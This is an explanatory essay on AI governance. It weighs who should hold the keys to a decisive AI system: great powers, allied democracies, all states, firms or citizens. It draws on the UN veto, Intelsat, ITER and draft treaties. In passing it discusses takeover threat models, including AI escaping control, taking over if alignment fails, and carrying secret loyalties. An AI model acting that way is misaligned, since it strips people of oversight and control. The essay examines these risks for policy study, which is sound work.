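# Who Should Hold the Keys to a Decisive AI System: Great Powers, All States, Firms or Citizens

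## What it means to hold the keys to a decisive AI system

A decisive AI system is one capable enough that whoever controls it could impose their will on the rest of the world. Nobody has built one. The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some researchers think the first superintelligence could be decisive, and several have proposed that a group should share authority over such a system, rather than any single person, company or country.

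Shared authority of this kind resembles a vault with several keys. A key holder is a party whose consent, alone or with that of others, the operators need before they use, change or release the system. The roster is the list of key holders and the weight each one carries. Who belongs on the roster is a political question that would remain open even if engineers solved every technical problem.

### From a lead to a decisive advantage

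The word "decisive" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* asks whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage". KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to the book, defines this as a lead in technology and other resources big enough to dominate the whole world. A state with a large nuclear arsenal falls short of this, because it can wreck much of the world but cannot make the other nuclear powers obey. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* makes the same distinction, noting that domination may require safety from any existing or future attack, while the power to destroy does not. Nobody is close to such a lead today. No company earns as much as 1 percent of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for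 AGI*, puts the United States' share at 26 percent.

A short head start can give one AI project a large advantage if progress is fast enough. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next team. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. A project that starts just behind the leader can therefore be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The gap shrinks if ideas leak to competitors, or if governments regulate the leader or seize its gains.

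KatjaGrace points out that copies of one AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if thousands of customers each directed their own copies. The advantage depends on whether one party directs all of them. That party need not be the team that built the system, which is why it makes sense to talk about handing out keys.

### Why the first AGI project might end up governing

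Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people do. In January 2026 a research organisation set out a case that the first project to build it could become a world government without anyone having planned one. The case, in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), goes roughly like this:

1. Alignment is achievable, so developers can make an AGI reliably pursue the aims they choose for it.
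2. The project has to choose those aims. In the most obvious arrangement its governing board has the last word wherever the written aims are unclear or need changing, so the board controls the AGI and whatever systems the AGI goes on to build.
3. AGI speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence soon follows, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
4. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, unless others check it quickly.
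5. There is then a moment at which the project determines what happens next for the world. It could give power away, for instance by publishing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone with enough computers can run), but that would be the project's own choice.

Forethought illustrates the fourth step with a hypothetical project that automates more than 99 percent of the economy, quickly builds an army, disarms other militaries without bloodshed and stops rivals from developing their own superintelligence. This scenario is speculative, as Forethought acknowledges.

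*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton, a broader term than "world government", as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship or a machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. The argument from AGI leads to a singleton of some sort but leaves open which sort, so the roster of possible keyholders matters.

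The argument depends mostly on the step from AGI to a decisive lead. Whether that step happens depends on how fast progress is, how long it continues before levelling off, and how much the project can do without outsiders such as chip suppliers. Nobody knows these quantities. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but claims only that the evidence cannot rule out one that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. This is enough to justify planning for such an explosion, but it falls well short of predicting one.

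The argument could fail if progress hits bottlenecks or competitors catch up. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this objection in a passage that KatjaGrace published with the reading guide. He argued that new technologies normally spread, because a small group with a good invention still does research more slowly than everyone else combined and usually earns more by selling the invention than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That figure is now dated. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a companion note, expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and by Christiano's arithmetic a project of that size would need only a tenfold jump. His point about diffusion is less dated,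 since it does not depend on the size of the budget.

Politics could also interrupt the sequence. A company has to get past its own government, which has far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post from Forethought's newsletter, nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Routes built around an AI company leader make up only about 8 percent, for this reason. These are largely gut estimates, with wide ranges. A government project faces no stronger authority at home, but other countries could threaten war or cut off essential chipmaking supplies until they got a copy of the weights. A coalition that already included the chip suppliers would be the hardest to check. So sharing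 a project among more countries makes a single dictator less likely and a world government more likely.

If alignment fails, the AI itself may take over, and then nobody holds any keys.

### What the keys open

The companion note's draft treaty for an international AGI project lists "major decisions" that give a good idea of what a key might govern. Five kinds of decision matter most for choosing who should hold the keys.

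One decision that comes with holding the keys is whether to train a stronger system. At present, the developer makes this decision alone. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's leaders want AI labs to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

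Another decision is what the system should aim at. The draft treaty would let members constrain the written specification of the AI's behaviour, for example to prevent loyalty to any one country or person. Another is whether to use the system against a rival. Forethought's list has no separate entry for this, so it would presumably fall under "deployment" or "enforcement", which is an awkward place for the decision that outsiders fear most. The remaining two are whether to release the weights, which nobody can take back once copies circulate, and whether to shut the system down.

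Suppose five people each hold one key to a safe, and the safe opens when any three of them turn their keys. The threshold is the number of holders who must agree before something happens, which here is three. Any three holders can also keep the safe shut by refusing, because the other two are too few to open it. A veto is the power of one holder, or a small group, to block a decision. No single holder has a veto in this example, but every holder would if the threshold were five. In general, with *n* equal keys and a threshold of *k*, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a decision.

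Someone who holds more keys than the others may have a veto, depending on the threshold. For example, one person might hold two of the five keys and three others one each. If opening the safe takes three keys, the person with two needs only one ally, but the other three can open it together without that person. If it takes four, they can't, so the person with two keys has a veto. The United States would have a similar veto under the draft treaty. It would hold 52 percent of the votes, and major decisions would need two thirds, so it could block any major decision but couldn't make one alone.

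Cryptographers can build such a safe out of numbers. Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* showed how to split a secret into *n* pieces so that any *k* of them recover it and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing. For a threshold of three, the method hides the secret as the height at which a randomly chosen parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, and therefore the secret, while two leave every possible secret equally likely. With five pieces and a threshold of three, the group can lose any two pieces and still recover the secret, and a thief who steals any two learns nothing. Giving a holder more points gives them more weight.

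### Keys to act and keys to stop

A key to act helps make something happen, such as a training run or a release, while a key to stop helps halt something already under way. The same parties can hold both, but the threshold for acting can differ from the threshold for stopping.

Forethought's plan has nine founding members. The project would encrypt the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that six of the nine must agree before anyone can decrypt them. It would also fit the data centres with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country can access. On the plainest reading, any one of these governments could shut them down alone. Bostrom wants to keep any one foreign country from halting an American project by itself, so he suggests that each of *M* countries regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would keep running only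 while at least *N* messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centres would shut down if six countries stopped sending messages but continue if only five did.

A good reason to make stopping easier than acting is that the holders can undo a mistaken halt, though they lose time, whereas a mistaken release of weights is permanent. But if stopping is easy, one unhappy member could block the whole project to extract concessions, or stall it while a rival catches up. Shamir had already noticed that giving every member a veto can paralyse a group.

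Comparing possible key holders is useful only if the keys actually control the hardware and its operators, which is a large assumption. The internet already has a system of shared keys, which protects the master key that lets computers check that domain names are genuine. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a key holder's account, describes how volunteers from the internet community bring physical keys to a secure site, where nothing can proceed without a quorum. The selection rules in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* bar people directly affiliated with the organisations that run the system. Even so, staff of one of those organisations perform the actual signing, and both secure sites are in the United States, whose government could shut out the foreign key holders. A decisive AI system adds further risks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns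 that an AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or that a few people could get exclusive access to its most dangerous abilities. In either case, the keys would no longer give their official holders control of the system.

### The candidates and the tests

There are five main candidates for the roster. A great-power club would give keys to the few strongest states, perhaps the five permanent members of the UN Security Council or only the United States and China. A coalition of allied democracies would resemble Forethought's nine founders, which are the United States, four close intelligence partners, and four countries essential to making advanced chips. A roster of all states would work through the United Nations or a similar body. A developer consortium would consist of the companies that build the most capable models. Citizen representation would bypass governments and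 firms by giving keys to people chosen by election or by lot, or by putting decisions to a public vote. Mixed rosters are also possible.

Four tests distinguish the candidates: legitimacy, speed, resistance to collusion and the reaction of outsiders. Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, whether or not they believe the decider has it. Speed matters because a roster of keyholders that needs months to agree may be useless in an intelligence explosion. Collusion is an agreement among enough holders to use the system for themselves against everyone else, and a roster that makes this easy defeats its own purpose. Forethought expects that countries left out of a prospective world government would be more likely to steal weights, skimp on safety to catch up, or bomb data centres, so a roster has to give outsiders some reason not to do these things. The tests conflict, since a short roster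 may decide quickly but enrage everyone who is not on it, and no candidate is likely to come first on all of them.

Some people reject the question of who should hold the keys, because they think nobody should build a system that needs them. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligent systems would be agents pursuing their own objectives, beyond anyone's control, and that alignment research lags far behind the growth in capabilities. If so, the people given the keys would be wrong to think they controlled the system. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks governments could enforce a ban. A handful of firms dominate the supply of advanced chips, and the largest data centres draw as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. But Miotti concedes in the same essay that better algorithms and hardware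 could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Miotti (2026) repeated the call for a ban in September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

Someone who believes that control is possible can also refuse the keys. Bostrom notes that when a single state goes bad, its people can emigrate and its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, but a bad singleton has no neighbours. He still sees a case for a good singleton, partly because it could prevent arms races and keep any one state from seizing a decisive advantage. A ban would need some of that same power. Some group of governments would hold the key to stopping development, because they would have to decide which projects count as superintelligence, what to do to a country that builds one anyway, and whether the ban should ever end.

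## Control by the great powers

Defenders of a great-power club can argue that an arrangement lasts only if everyone able to wreck it has agreed to it, and that few governments could wreck a deal on AI. They can argue this without believing that the strongest states deserve control. China or the United States could ignore a treaty written without it, train its own system and protect the project with nuclear weapons. Most other countries could neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop someone else from winning, so their agreement matters less.

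A small group also has less bargaining to do. Two parties have one relationship to manage, five have ten, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. If everyone must agree, each extra party adds another chance of refusal. If each government independently accepted 90 percent of proposals, two governments would both accept about 81 percent, and five would all accept about 59 percent. Real governments don't decide independently, and two hostile ones may agree on less than five friendly ones.

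### The bargain of 1945

The UN Security Council is the obvious precedent for control by the great powers. Its planners had watched the League of Nations fail. The United States never joined, and Japan, Germany and Italy had all left by 1937. To get the strongest states to join the new organisation and stay in it, the planners had to give them a veto.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the main voting rule for the UN Security Council at Yalta in February 1945. Under the UN Charter, five of the Council's eleven members were permanent (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and six served two-year terms. A substantive decision needed seven votes, and any permanent member could block it.

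Fifty states met in San Francisco in April 1945 to finish the Charter, and many of the smaller ones attacked the great powers' veto. Australia proposed removing the veto from the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers answered that nobody could expect them to accept the duty of keeping the peace if others could commit them to action they opposed. Tom Connally, a US senator and delegate, tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show the meeting that rejecting the veto would mean losing the Charter.

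The smaller states promised to carry out the Council's decisions, but they got something in exchange. A permanent member cannot use its veto to keep a dispute off the agenda, and a country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully (though not when it votes on force). The five permanent members also needed two more votes to act. The General Assembly, where every state has one vote, gained the right to discuss anything within the Charter's scope. Latin American governments won explicit recognition of collective self-defence, so a veto in the Council could not stop them from defending one another. The smaller states also got the prospect of a conference to review the Charter, but any amendment would need ratification by all five permanent members.

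None of the five has left since. This is decent evidence that a veto keeps great powers inside an organisation, although nuclear deterrence may explain part of it. Staying inside is also a weak measure of success for a body that often cannot act when the five disagree. The veto also means the Council can never act against a permanent member. This would be a serious gap for AI, because the Council could not police the states most able to build a decisive system.

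### Five powers or two

One way to form a great-power club for AI is to use the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The Council already exists, and the UN Charter obliges every member state to carry out its decisions. But Russia, Britain and France are not leading AI developers. Three of the five vetoes would belong to governments with no frontier programme to give up, and each could demand unrelated favours in return for its consent.

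A club of only the United States and China avoids this problem, because each would make a concession the other wants. However, it would have no legal authority over the other 191 UN members, so it would have to persuade or coerce them.

Choosing between these versions partly means deciding whether nuclear arms or frontier AI should qualify a state for a seat. The original five permanent members did not get their seats because of nuclear weapons, since delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later recognised the same five countries as nuclear-weapon states because they had all tested a device before 1967. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since then without gaining a permanent seat.

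If a club only wants to stop development, frontier AI capability is probably the better qualification for membership, since a halt needs the consent of whoever would otherwise be training. Nuclear arms matter more if somebody is about to finish a decisive system, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong motive to interfere and the means to do it. By the same reasoning, the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines deserve seats too, since they could also stop a project. A club that included everyone who could wreck the deal would therefore not neatly match either the list of frontier AI powers or the list of nuclear powers.

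Requiring members to have frontier AI also gives governments that want to join a reason to start frontier programmes, which the club is trying to discourage. A cut-off date like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would remove that incentive, but it would fix the membership according to who happened to be ahead on that day.

### A two-power council to enforce a halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty for the two-power version in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before building superintelligence, so their treaty would stop the work, possibly for decades.

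Any country could join the agreement, but an Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as its initial members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap may be smaller now, since Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues think the two governments could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers failed.

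The council would set policy, approve the budget and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. It would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that one party suspects. The council's two members would both have to agree to any positive decision, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits on training immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

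The draft defines those limits by the number of calculations a training run uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when Scher and colleagues were writing. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ could go ahead only if American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, approved it in writing. The rule applies to every party, so a laboratory in Brazil would need permission from both Washington and Beijing. Because the rule names those two countries, the laboratory would, as the text stands, still need permission from both if the council later grew.

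Verification would start with the chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 such chips, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. The two powers would also keep spying on each other, since the draft is written for parties that do not trust each other.

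Better algorithms are a bigger problem than hidden chips. The computation needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² calculations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today, so the draft also bans some AI research. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which is much less reliable than counting chips.

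The council could expand, and Scher and colleagues expect it to include states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but they leave the names to negotiation. In the meantime, it could invite other parties to join its debates without a vote. They also want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it stays flexible, and under a consensus rule each new member would add a veto. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan follow the rules without joining, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

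These keys all govern a halt, not the use of a decisive system, which makes them much easier to share. If the two powers disagree about a training run, it doesn't happen, and both can accept that. A council in charge of a working system would have to agree on what to do with it, and doing nothing might be a victory for one side, for example if the other wanted to use the system to end a war. The council would also have to guard the system against theft. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the halt, but they don't say who would hold its keys.

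### The Manhattan Trap

A halt by two powers works only if both prefer it to racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that both powers should prefer it, and they start from two premises that people also use to justify a race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive.

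If both premises hold, a state that races is in danger even if it is ahead. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it, or steal the results and keep pace. An advantage large enough to overwhelm other nuclear powers would probably require very rapid progress, which is when developers are most likely to lose control of the system. Even if the state kept control, the few people directing the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

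Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their illustrative payoffs to one state are as follows:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
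| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, so even a government only 12 percent confident that its rival will hold back should do the same. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still be enough.

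This encouraging result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing against a rival that holds back. Katzke and Futerman keep it low because of the dangers they describe, but a government may value winning alone more highly. If it sets the payoff at 9, it needs to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it sets the payoff above 10, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and should race whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own system will escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. For a state that cares only about its own survival and regards defeat as no better than extinction, building is less risky than holding back.

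The premise that governments understand the situation also looks doubtful. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Trump has said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China. A government could back its AI companies for ordinary economic and military reasons and end up in the race without ever weighing these dangers. Leaders' interests can also differ from those of their states. An authoritarian leader has no liberal democracy to lose, and any leader who wanted to stay in power might welcome the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman count as a drawback.

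Katzke and Futerman's case for verification has a weak point. They draw on research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the technology isn't widely used across the economy, and they expect superintelligence projects to meet both conditions. But the companies now trying to build superintelligence also sell general-purpose models to the public, and it isn't obvious how an inspector would tell a training run for superintelligence from one for a commercial model. Very large data centres are at least easy to see, though Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

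At best, then, the argument supports mutual restraint among governments that already fear superintelligence. It gives much less support to joint ownership of a finished system. Once a system works and its controllers trust it, much of the danger that made racing unattractive has passed, so one of them may have more to gain by seizing the system than it had by racing to build one.

### A reactor that rivals own together

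Rivals own some technology jointly. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, grew out of the 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays about 45 percent of the construction cost and the others about 9 percent each, mostly by making components. All members get access to the results.

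Spreading the manufacturing of the ITER fusion reactor over several countries works a little like splitting a key, because each member depends on parts the others make. Leaving is also costly, since under the 2006 agreement a member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction costs. The arrangement has survived severe hostility between members, and Russia still shipped a giant magnet to the site in November 2022, nine months after it invaded Ukraine.

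ITER, though, is weak evidence about a decisive AI system. Nobody could dominate the world by getting fusion to work a few months early, so no member has much reason to seize the reactor or to fear that another will. The members also run their own fusion programmes, whereas a club guarding a decisive AI system could not let its members run their own AI programmes. A thief could also copy a model's weights, but not a reactor weighing thousands of tonnes. Finally, ITER was originally due to start operating in about 2016, but the schedule announced in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034. An 18-year delay is tolerable in fusion research, but not for a club trying to stay ahead of outside AI developers.

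### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced two commitments on AI: a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry listed both as a single item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which calls the technology AI throughout. The White House announced the same commitments and added that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident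 channel*.

The White House did not say what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz noted it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also said the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's Russian-language report, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), presents this as Xi's own remark, not a joint commitment. Trump said some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The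 AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The most specific claim came a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

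None of these announcements limits what either country may train, lets either inspect the other's data centres, or requires one to get the other's consent for anything, so neither government gained control over the other's AI development. An incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war. But the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews (2026) ran the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*.

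The first AI dialogue between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024, gives some reason for caution. The delegations were mismatched, since the United States sent technical experts while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Geneva channel lapsed when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, and a two-key system would have to survive many such changes.

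### Rewarding power

Many people's first objection will be that control by the great powers gives states authority because they are strong, and gives authoritarian governments a permanent say over everyone's future. In practice, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, whom Chinese citizens cannot vote out, would hold China's key.

Defenders of giving China a key can reply that excluding it would not make it weaker. China can already build frontier AI, and a key would at least bring that ability under a rule. If the key worked only together with an American one, Beijing could block actions but not impose them alone. But the rest of the world would have no comparable protection against what the two countries agreed to do.

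Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarians, since it centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They answer that the current path is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This is a good reason to prefer a two-power halt to an unchecked race, but it gives little reason to prefer two powers to a larger group of states, which would also prevent one person or company from taking control.

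The word "permanent" is the hardest part of the objection to answer. In 1945 the five wrote their veto into the procedure for amending the Charter, so nobody can remove it without their consent. The general review conference that the smaller states hoped for has never met, and Britain and France still have their seats although their power relative to other countries has greatly declined. The founders of an AI club could avoid repeating this by making every key expire after ten years unless the members, old and new, agreed to renew it. An expiry date could work for a halt, because when the halt lapsed the two powers would be roughly where they started. But whoever physically controlled a decisive system on the last day would have little reason to negotiate again.

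## Control by a coalition of allied democracies

A coalition of democracies would keep authoritarian governments from controlling a decisive AI system, but it would also leave China with no share of that control. Its likely members already share secrets and make much of the equipment an AI project needs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a joint project of the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one state or one technology giant.

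The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a much more specific plan, which Forethought published in January 2026. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

### How the United States came to share its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it committed itself to a shared one before consulting European governments, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Congress created a company called COMSAT to work with other countries on the network. Before any of them had signed up, COMSAT raised $200 million in an oversubscribed share sale and ordered the first satellite. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology.

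The United States had mostly political reasons. The Soviet Union had just put the first man in space, and Kennedy wanted a quick victory. A network that reached poor countries would spread American influence there, whereas the telephone company AT&T was planning a system for the profitable routes between rich ones. Other countries also had to host ground stations and agree to reserve radio frequencies, so Washington needed some foreign consent anyway.

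The United States negotiated with a small group because that was faster. It feared that the Soviet Union would stall any talks at the United Nations, and it expected developing countries there to favour one vote per country. The Europeans bargained as a bloc, and the United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The countries signed an interim treaty in August 1964, two years after Congress acted.

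Under that treaty, each member's votes matched the percentage of the costs it paid. The text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the United States 61 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. (Forethought's history has 60.1 for the United States, which looks like two digits swapped.)

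If the members could not agree unanimously, most business needed only a simple majority, which the United States had by itself. On fourteen matters, including budgets, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The United States held 61 votes and the other members held 39 between them, so a proposal needed 73.5. The United States could therefore veto any of these proposals, but to pass one it had to win over about a third of the other members' votes.

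Washington needed 12.5 votes from other members to pass a proposal. The European members had 30.5 votes, and if they all refused, Washington could get only 8.5, from Canada, Australia and Japan, so the proposal failed. But for some early decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Those three countries then had exactly enough votes, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not prevent them. Washington still needed more than one ally, because Britain's 8.4 votes fell just short.

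When new members joined, the existing members' votes shrank in proportion, but the new members together could hold no more than 17 votes. At that limit the United States would still have had about 50.6 votes, and the new members could have supplied the extra 12.5 without any European support. In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The network covered the globe by 1969.

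In return for these terms, the United States had promised to negotiate a permanent treaty, which the members hoped to have in force by 1970. It took effect on 12 February 1973 (United Nations, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981). The treaty capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much of the network the United States used, and COMSAT lost its role as manager.

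So a dominant country kept its promise and gave up its majority. This is encouraging, but all sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and a country gives up less when it shares an advantage it is about to lose anyway. An intelligence explosion could instead widen the leader's advantage. As Forethought concedes, the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control.

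### Intelsat for AGI

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan are the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries in the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Other countries could join later by buying equity, and China would be encouraged to do so. Large companies could buy equity too.

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved it and could verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. He wants the project to have a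 big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

Votes would follow equity, with some exceptions:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| States in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. States in good standing (non-members that forgo frontier training in return for benefits) would receive their 10 percent without paying for it, so the other holders would cover the whole cost. If the project needed $1 trillion and sold all the equity on offer, the eight partners would together invest about $167 billion. The plan ties votes to equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as something only members get, so it is unclear whether states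 in good standing could vote with their equity.

The draft treaty counts choices about the AI's specification, deployment, enforcement and the release of weights as major decisions. It also counts five others: which company to hire, whether to hand the technology to private companies, whether to reject a would-be member, which non-members are in good standing, and whether to amend the treaty.

A general policy on scaling up responsibly would need two thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could decide by itself when to train the next system and how large to make it. This fits MacAskill's aims. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day.

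### Counting the votes

A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). If all the equity carries votes, the founders together have 67 percent, just over two thirds, and everyone else has 33 percent, just too little to block a decision. If the founders agreed, they could pass anything, and outsiders' votes would matter only when the founders disagreed.

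Without the condition on founders, the United States could prevail in a disagreement among them without any partner's support. It would need about 14.7 percentage points on top of its own 52, and could get all of them from countries that had bought equity later. The condition means it would also have to persuade five of its eight partners, so any four could block it. The four other Five Eyes countries could do so together, as could the four chip countries.

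Under this condition, New Zealand's consent counts for as much as Japan's, though New Zealand would have little influence elsewhere in the project. If the eight partners divided their equity in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 percent, well short of the 1 percent a country needs for a seat on the board.

Sales to companies would also shift power towards Washington. Because companies can't vote, each share they buy drops out of the count, and the remaining votes weigh more. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and states in good standing could vote, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. The table gives the American share of the votes in the extreme cases:

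| | States in good standing vote | They don't vote |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the whole 23% | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Companies buy the whole 23% | 67.5% | 77.6% |

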